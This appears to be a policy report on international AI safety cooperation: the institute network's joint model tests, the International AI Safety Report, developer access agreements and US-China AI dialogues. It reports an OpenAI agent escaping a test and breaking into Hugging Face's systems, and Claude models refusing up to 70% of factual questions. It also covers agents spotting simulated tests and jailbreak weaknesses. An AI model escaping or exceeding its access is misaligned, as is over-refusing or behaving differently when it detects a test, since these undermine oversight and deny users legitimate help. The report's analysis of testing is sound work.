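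The Seoul commitments now add little to the legal duties of large American developers. Their main contribution came before European and Californian lawmakers finished their rules. By then, a dozen companies had written frameworks, which made it harder for the industry to argue that nobody could write one. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, had predicted in Seoul that the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

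The promises could still matter for companies that do little business in Europe or California, but so far those companies have the worst record of keeping them. By December 2025, ten of the 13 signatories from North America and Europe had published a framework, compared with only two of the seven from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

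## How meetings become lasting partnerships

The international network of AI safety institutes began with a short text at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They suggested creating tests together and sharing information about what models can do, but assigned no staff or money.

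Some institutes had already begun to work in pairs. Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had all founded theirs since the Bletchley Park summit, and in April 2024 the American institute and the EU's AI Office announced that they would develop testing tools together, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The British and American governments signed a testing agreement the same month. These pairs would probably have cooperated without the Seoul text, but it gave smaller institutes a way to join.

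### The network's first two years

The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the American institute as chair. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya is a member although it had not signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy, which had signed it, are represented only through the EU.

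The members chose four areas of work: research, better testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and helping more countries take part. Governments and charities also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated images, sound and text, which people can use for fraud or sexual abuse. That total seems to include only the first year of a four-year South Korean pledge worth $7.2 million.

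In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain had become its coordinator. The membership stayed the same, but the members now describe their aim as improving the science of measuring what AI can do.

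The members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, and in Seoul the next summer alongside another large machine-learning conference. They also planned to meet at the New Delhi summit, but they no longer need a summit host to bring them together.

### Testing the same models in different countries

The institutes have published three joint tests. They ran the tests mainly to compare methods, so the scores are weak evidence of whether any model was safe to release.

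| Exercise | Models | Languages | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of the three tests | United States, Britain and Singapore |
| Multilingual test, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | 10 | Singapore, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia; Britain ran the cyberattack tests |
| Agent test, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for cyberattacks | 9 for fraud and data leaks | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; Britain, the EU and Australia for cyberattacks |

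In the pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and got different scores. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore first measured 89.9% and the Americans 96.4%. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to how their software picked out the final answer and how long a response they allowed. A correct solution can count as wrong if the program cuts the model off before it finishes. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

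A reading test produced a larger gap because the Americans deliberately spent extra time on detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it only basic instructions. The scores were 82.7 for the United States, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. Gaps like this make a shared threshold of little use unless testers also share a method. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge, American testers would find that the model needed them, while British testers would find that the same model did not.

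For the multilingual test, the institutes translated about 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and copyright. Native speakers then judged whether the models' answers were acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, without saying which was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but on privacy they were weaker in English than in other languages. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these acceptably.

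The institutes also used a third model to grade the answers, and it disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese ones. It often accepted harmful answers because they opened with a warning. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The automated grader accepted the reply because it was factual and advised consulting a lawyer, but the human grader rejected it because it gave too much detail about what to do.

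The meaning of some prompts depended on the country. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt meant to test copyright infringement used T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped a Canadian copy it would not be helping with infringement. A team from a single country could easily have missed this.

The institutes changed their methods from one exercise to the next. For the multilingual test, they agreed in advance on how to prompt the model in the cyberattack tasks. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved time compared with the pilot. For the agent test, they used two automated graders instead of one and kept the automated grades off the human graders' sheets so that people would not copy them. They also recorded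 whether an agent had misunderstood a task or made something up (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

The agents passed far fewer safety tests than the chatbots, averaging about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These figures exaggerate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in this way. Translation caused more failures. For example, if a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent could not find the person. Some agents also identified the test as a simulation, which makes their behaviour a poor guide to what they would do for a real customer.

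The cyberattack tests showed that results can depend on settings. One model did worse when the testers made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Seah and colleagues name one model as the one that did worse, and the summary in the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* names the other, so even careful testers need someone to check their reports. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), made almost no difference. The models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

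In July 2026, twenty months after the pilot, the network issued its first guide for independent testers, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends grading all models by the same criteria and checking automated graders against human judgements on a sample of answers. Both recommendations address problems the institutes had encountered in their joint tests, although the guide also draws heavily on existing American guidance.

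The members limited the guide to automated tests, mostly of what models can do. They left out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and trials of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. These tests matter most for the severe risks that brought the institutes together. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will give agents particular attention next. By 2026, companies were already using agents for work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the network is improving its methods more slowly than developers are improving their models.

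### China's place outside the network

China is not a member of the network, and no published list of participants in the joint tests includes a Chinese body. Scientists from governments outside the network came to San Francisco, but NIST did not name them. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, described China's part in the network's meetings and tests as uncertain.

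China's counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is itself a network. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two state research institutes, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. They launched it around the Paris summit, where it held an official side event on progress in AI and its uses. The summit gave the association an international audience before any member of the institutes' network had agreed to test a model with it.

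Contacts since then have been less formal than membership. The association had a chance to meet foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes contributed to Singapore's 2026 research agenda alongside people from Chinese companies. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Such a system would let the two countries warn each other, but it would not make their test results comparable.

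Three friendly institutes that met every week still differed by more than six points on school mathematics, so American and Chinese testers who have never compared code could differ by much more. Each side might then suspect the other of hiding a dangerous result, even if the gap came only from how each had set up the test. A joint exercise on a model that anyone can download would reveal few secrets and could prevent some of that suspicion.

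### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit, the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of what scientists know about advanced AI. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. This is one of the clearest cases of a summit creating something new, because the governments had no comparable review before and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the series to Bletchley Park.

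Researchers write the report under Bengio's direction, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The panel gives "technical feedback only" and does not endorse any particular policy, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). A government that backs the report has therefore helped review the evidence but has not promised to act on it.

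The member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This lets them argue over every sentence but makes it hard for them to dispute the findings later. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, does not need such approval. It can therefore describe a danger that a government would rather not mention, though that government can also ignore the report more easily.

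The 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may impose unnecessary rules, but one that waits for proof may act too late. It covered a wide range of harms, including risks to privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition concentrated on newer risks from the most capable models and gave more space to how developers and societies can manage them. It reported that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that ways of managing them were improving but still insufficient. Because a yearly report dates quickly, the team also published two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

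Britain, China and the EU backed the 2026 edition of the report, but the United States, which had backed the first, declined. The lack of American backing does not weaken the report's evidence, but it makes the report less useful as a common starting point for talks between Washington and Beijing.

Later negotiators have used the report less than its organisers hoped. The leaders in Seoul wrote that they intended to use it to guide their policies, and Singapore's 2025 research agenda built on it. But the Paris and New Delhi declarations left out the severe dangers it describes. The report came to focus more on the most capable models while the summits paid them less attention, so hosts had less and less use for its main findings. The UN's scientific panel now gives negotiators a second source of evidence.

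### Access to unreleased models

The network's pilot and multilingual tests used models that anyone could download. An institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. The companies at Bletchley Park accepted the idea of such tests in 2023, but the American institute did not reach its first formal agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, until August 2024.

Late that year, the American and British institutes had access to OpenAI's o1 model for a limited period and ran separate but complementary tests. NIST says they gave OpenAI their findings before the public release. The company therefore had a chance to act on them, though this does not show that it changed anything.

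The Bletchley summit deserves some of the credit for this access. In London on the summit's opening day, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute. But two days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and in July several companies had promised the White House that they would allow outside testing. The United States might well have reached the same agreements a little later without the summit. Britain had no such order, so its access probably owed more to the summit.

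On 5 May 2026 the American institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they cover tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions shows what could happen if someone stole the model or found a way round its filters, rather than what an ordinary user could do with the safeguards on. When it announced the agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

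NIST attributes the new agreements to instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and to the administration's AI plan, and does not mention any summit. The technology news site MeriTalk reported that CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. The summit contributed at most indirectly, by helping Britain and the United States start institutes that later governments found useful for their own reasons.

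### Companies that cooperated without a summit

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, more than three months before the Bletchley Park summit. Amazon and Meta joined the following May. The members publish common methods for managing severe risks, and in March 2025 they announced an agreement to tell each other about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. Outsiders can't see what the companies tell each other, so it is hard to know how often one company's warning has led another to fix something.

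The forum also arose under government pressure. Its founders announced it five days after their companies had made safety commitments at the White House. It has since worked alongside the institutes. A research fund that its members support promised $1 million towards the network's work on AI-generated content.

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of these were already available to customers, but each company relaxed some safeguards outside the models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published the results in August.

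Both companies reported faults in their own models as well as their rival's. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual knowledge, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons. However, o3 matched or outperformed the Claude models in many of the tests of harmful behaviour. A company's own testers might have missed some of these problems, because they tend to look for the failures they already expect.

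No government convened this exercise, and it covered more capable models than the network's published tests had. It involved only two companies, both in San Francisco, whose staff know each other well, and it depended on the companies' goodwill. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over a breach of its terms, although it said access for safety tests would continue. According to *AISN #82*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, the two companies nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

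Developers thus don't need a summit to compare safety methods, and they can move faster without one. Summits bring in people the companies would have had little reason to include. Although OpenAI and Anthropic could hire Kiswahili speakers, Kenya's institute used its knowledge of the country to write fraud tasks for the agent test and helped judge the results. Government institutes can also test models for several competing developers, none of which would give an unreleased model to a rival. Summits are therefore most useful at the start, when a government needs a reason to set up an institute or send its staff to work with another country's. Regular technical work can then continue over video calls and at research conferences.

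### When a government changes its priorities

Doubts about the network's future began when it launched. Donald Trump had won the American presidential election two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, and Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether concerns about the American institute would hamper cooperation. Some of the promises made that week soon looked doubtful. The largest American contribution to the network's research, $3.8 million, was to come from USAID, the foreign-aid agency that the new administration closed in 2025.

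The administration kept the institute but changed its aims. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The list of participants in the agent test included no American testers, although the other institutes used software that CAISI had written for one of the cyberattack benchmarks. CAISI then hosted the meeting in San Diego. The United States has stayed involved where the work helps it set testing standards, but has withdrawn support from the safety report, which offers less direct benefit to American companies.

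The members' new emphasis on measurement methods has made the network more durable, because an administration that dislikes talk of AI safety can still see the value of accurate measurement. But it also gives members less reason to discuss what a government should do when a model fails a test, and the stated aim of countering authoritarian influence makes it harder to imagine China joining.

Access to models proved more fragile than cooperation on methods. The Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give new models to the British institute before release. It had reversed that decision by 11 October 2026, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The companies may again give Britain early access without angering Washington. While the request stood, however, the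 institute could have lost its chance to test new American models because of a decision in Washington, even though it had trained staff and willing partners.

Two days after that report, Britain and Canada announced a renewed partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists sharing information on the risks of frontier models, coordinating tests and possibly exchanging staff. Such an agreement can preserve expertise and working relationships if a larger partner loses interest, but it can't replace access to the most capable models, because the companies that build them are mostly American.

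## How unofficial US-China talks relate to official ones

China is not a member of the network of safety institutes, so American and Chinese specialists have had to discuss dangerous AI elsewhere. Since 2019 they have met mostly in small private groups. Their governments held one round of official talks in 2024. More than two years later, in September 2026, they agreed to meet again and to warn each other of AI incidents. Participants in the unofficial talks say their work prepared the official ones.

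### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented unofficial channel connects the Brookings Institution with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Several participants told its history in a public discussion, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, recalled that talk of an AI arms race was growing around 2018, after the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players. He and his colleagues feared that each country would rush to build military AI because it did not know what the other intended. In July 2019 Brookings staff proposed a dialogue to Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice-minister who chaired CISS, and the two teams first met that October.

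Colin Kahl, who had run policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, later led the American team. The team also includes Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The Chinese team draws on more than 20 experts, including Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist from Shanghai. The money comes from the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the scientists' dialogue in Venice, and from the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. By January 2025 the teams had held 11 rounds, meeting in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video.

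For the first few years the participants published nothing. Before the early rounds each side wrote memos, and Meserole thought the most valuable were those on how AI systems fail. If Americans believe that Chinese officers don't understand the technology's faults and will use it anyway, they have a reason to cut corners too, and vice versa. The memos showed that specialists on both sides knew about the faults. In a stag hunt, knowing that the other side understands the faults makes caution more attractive, although at first only the participants had this knowledge.

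Schneider added scenarios to get participants away from their prepared positions. The early ones were short hypotheticals about an AI-enabled weapon going off by accident, AI-made disinformation, or AI and nuclear weapons. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider learned what each side feared most by comparing them.

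The teams found that they were using the same words for different things, so they wrote a glossary. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government had already published rather than trying to agree on common ones, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They published the glossary that August. The five official nuclear powers had needed ten years to produce a joint glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2022, and Xiao said this example had encouraged the teams.

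By spring 2024 the participants had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should follow international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They disagreed about how soon AI might reach human-level general intelligence. The Chinese participants tended to be more sceptical, though Xiao said that Chinese scientists were divided too. Schneider argued that what leaders believed mattered more than who was right, because a leader who thinks a system is as capable as a human general may let it make a general's decisions.

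### Company staff in Geneva and retired officials in Thailand

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. A private mediation group, the Shaikh Group, convened the talks, and the newspaper reported that the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them. Only the Western side included people who build frontier models. Chinese professors could describe research in their country, but not what ByteDance or Baidu planned to do.

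Another series focuses on weapons. Its participants began discussing AI around 2018 and met in Thailand in May 2024, the same week as the first official talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* is based on interviews with two of the Americans. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, and the other was a former senior official who asked not to be named.

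In one of this group's exercises, an autonomous weapon belonging to one of two fictional countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", hits a plane and kills the other country's pilot. The country that owns the weapon says the algorithm made a mistake. The players soon saw that nobody would believe this when relations were tense. The former official thought the exercise had persuaded Chinese participants that broad principles were not enough. The group had already worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and it then drafted standards for testing them. The drafts also covered investigations after an accident, because neither military would let the other's investigators in. A country would need a way to show that it had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of use until it had fixed the fault.

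The Americans hoped to finish the proposed standards in Thailand and planned to start on a new subject, the use of generative AI to design chemical and biological weapons. They had discussed their plans with Pentagon officials before leaving and expected to report back.

The number of such talks has grown. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, wrote in September 2026 that Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. That figure covers the whole West, so the number of mainly US-China dialogues is probably lower.

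### The official talks of 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the two governments sent different kinds of delegation. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, with support from the technology agencies, and seemed to treat AI as one part of steadying the relationship. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation, which included specialists in AI safety and sensitive technologies. The Americans complained that China misused AI, and the Chinese complained about limits on chip exports. Both sides called the meeting constructive, but they issued no joint statement and started no projects.

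Later that year the governments agreed to hold a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it did not take place. Hass blamed poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the first round "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. He helps run an unofficial dialogue, so he has a reason to stress preparation, but the mismatched delegations support his account. Politics also mattered, as Donald Trump won the election that November and his administration at first showed little interest in safety talks with China and concentrated on chips.

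The Geneva meeting casts some doubt on the claim that unofficial talks prepare official ones. By then, Brookings and CISS had been meeting for more than four years, partly to help their governments gain the confidence to talk directly. If the officials still arrived without a common agenda, either the advice had not reached them or they had not used it.

The one clear result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant advance from otherwise modest discussions. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI could still be used in the systems that detect missiles or advise a president, and a false alarm from such a system could lead a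 human to order a nuclear strike. Neither government can check how the other's command system works. Sun Chenghao, a CISS researcher, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on more detailed limits, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026

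Trump visited Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them to a competitor. Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

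On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. The United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, the Associated Press reported (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of these talks. Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

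The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts, which are almost identical. Both establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and says that both leaders agreed to use it, while the State Council calls it AI. It is unusual for two governments to differ in public over whether they settled on a name, though no one has identified any practical effect.

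Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.

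| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Candid and constructive; raised misuse of AI, including by China | In-depth, professional and constructive; objected to American restrictions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state groups (Bessent) | Agreement to start a dialogue; no agenda given |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Proposal for a system to notify each other of AI incidents | First AI dialogue under the trade consultations; no details |
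| Washington, September 2026 | "Super intelligence" dialogue, next exchange by November; incident channel | AI dialogue, next exchange in November; incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans always involved in military decisions (Bessent) | Closer communication on AI's security risks; AI always under human control |

In one interview, Bessent first said the Shenzhen agreement was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Only the first version would clearly cover a small drone choosing a target. Xi's sentence is broad enough to include weapons, but it gives Chinese officers no specific rule to follow. Until both governments publish the same text, the agreement is one official's description of a conversation, and it is weaker than the Lima statement, which Chinese experts such as Sun treat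 as an existing consensus between the two countries.

### What the incident channel still lacks

Neither government has defined an incident. The White House fact sheet gives no definition (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, Bessent had said that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

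A recent case shows why the definition matters. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain it (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so Washington could call this a domestic matter. Beijing could reply that Chinese developers use Hugging Face too, and that an agent able to break into one platform might break into another. Both positions would be reasonable under the September agreement.

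A developer is usually the first to notice that its model has misbehaved, and it may take days to understand what happened. Its government can warn the other country only after the company has reported the problem and somebody has judged how serious it is. Xiao describes a gap between the people who understand frontier AI, most of whom work in companies and universities, and the officials who have authority in a crisis. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

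A crisis line can fail even when it is staffed. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work may matter as much as the AI channel, since an accident with an AI-enabled weapon would first be a military crisis.

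Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, neither Bessent in his published remarks nor Xinhua in its account said that this exchange had taken place or that the channel had opened. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but AI may get little time because they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, which makes a side agreement between the two presidents more likely than any agreement by the whole group.

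### Shared people, wording and timing

Several people have credited the unofficial talks with official results. An American participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the 2023 summit without the unofficial talks. The participant argued that the subject was so complicated that officials had to become comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders. Kahl said he was proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed a principle his dialogue had agreed on. Forrest went further and traced the nuclear agreement to the glossary. All three helped to run, pay for or conduct such talks, and none of them was negotiating for either government at the time.

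Participants could pass ideas on to their governments. Former American officials can brief their old colleagues, as the Thailand group did at the Pentagon, and Fu Ying had been one of China's most senior diplomats. This route would better explain the 2024 statement than the 2026 agreement, because Bessent and He Lifeng lead their countries' trade talks and neither comes from the group of AI and defence specialists who had been meeting since 2019.

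Kimmel asked seven former American officials with negotiating experience and six people from unofficial talks or AI safety work to rate 12 possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials were less optimistic about almost every topic. They gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair widely shared software. Thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, can't represent either profession, but their answers suggest that the other group may not share one group's view of which topics are promising.

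The nuclear statement offers the closest match in wording. Brookings published the two teams' understanding about human control before the Geneva talks, and at least six months before Biden and Xi affirmed much the same thing, so the unofficial talks could have influenced the official statement. However, the United States had already adopted the policy for its own weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it did not need an unofficial dialogue to think of the idea. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment. The talks may well have helped with the harder task of getting Beijing to agree, by giving Chinese experts years to examine the promise and tell their government that it was not a trap. The missile-defence discussions at Pugwash followed a similar pattern, with an idea that began among Americans.

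Official work could also explain the agreement. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing it, and Kimmel writes that the two governments set up a working group on nuclear command in 2024. Official and unofficial work may both have contributed.

On 12 May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao called for ways to communicate about AI incidents. On 3 September she proposed starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Seventeen days later, Bessent announced the American proposal for an incident channel.

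But the proposal came from Washington, and Xiao had complained in the same September article that Beijing was leaving much of the agenda to the Americans. The idea is also old, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. Xiao's article makes many other suggestions, including a list of infrastructure that neither side should attack, shared methods for labelling AI-made images, and work on protecting children. None of these appears in the September summit's published lines on AI. When experts make enough proposals, governments are likely to adopt something that resembles one of them.

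The longer record also suggests that unofficial talks can have ideas ready for when governments decide to talk, but can't bring about that decision. Unofficial groups discussed AI for about five years before Biden and Xi put it on their agenda in November 2023. By then ChatGPT had been public for a year, and China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks earlier. After May 2024 the official talks stopped for more than two years, while the unofficial ones continued.

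### Trade, accidents and the leaders' own reasons

The 2026 agreement came largely out of trade bargaining. Finance and trade officials negotiated it during the eighth round of their economic consultations. The White House announced it alongside a Chinese promise to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and two pandas for an American zoo, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The trade talks had negotiators who met regularly and reported to their leaders, which the Geneva process had lacked. But there is no public sign that either side made a trade concession to get the AI channel, and chip controls, the most obvious thing to exchange for it, were kept out of the discussion.

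Rapid progress in AI and accidents involving it are another likely cause. In May, Bessent pointed to a leap in the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model when he described the coming talks. The Hugging Face break-in could explain why the September agreement dealt with incidents, whereas Bessent's main concern in May had been to keep models away from non-state groups. It can't explain the decision to hold a dialogue, which the presidents had made two months before the break-in.

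Trump and Xi also had their own reasons to announce a dialogue. Hass pointed out in the summer that they had created an expectation of progress by announcing it in May, when they knew they would meet again in September. They planned four meetings in 2026 and needed results from each, and a channel without definitions was easy to announce. Xi had made AI safety one of the four main themes of his speech at the Shanghai conference in July, where China and its partners also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. An agreement with Washington supported his claim to be a responsible leader on AI safety. Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, could show that he was managing its risks without accepting limits on American companies.

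These explanations account for the timing of the 2026 agreement better than the unofficial talks do. The talks are more likely to have influenced its content, though the evidence for this is only moderate on human control of weapons and weak on the incident channel. A dated memo from an unofficial group in a negotiator's files, or a negotiator's own account of where the proposal came from, would change that assessment.

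### Objections to the unofficial talks

One objection is that the two sides differ in their government ties and their openness. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than Americans have to theirs, and the Thailand group's experience is consistent with this. The former American official described a heated exchange about acceptable error rates with "a Chinese official", who suggested that a safety level of 75% was enough and, when challenged, asked if that meant "One dead American?" The Chinese participant may have been joking. If he was a serving official, the meeting was really track 1.5, because private Americans were talking with a representative of the Chinese government. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for comparable public statements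 from China.

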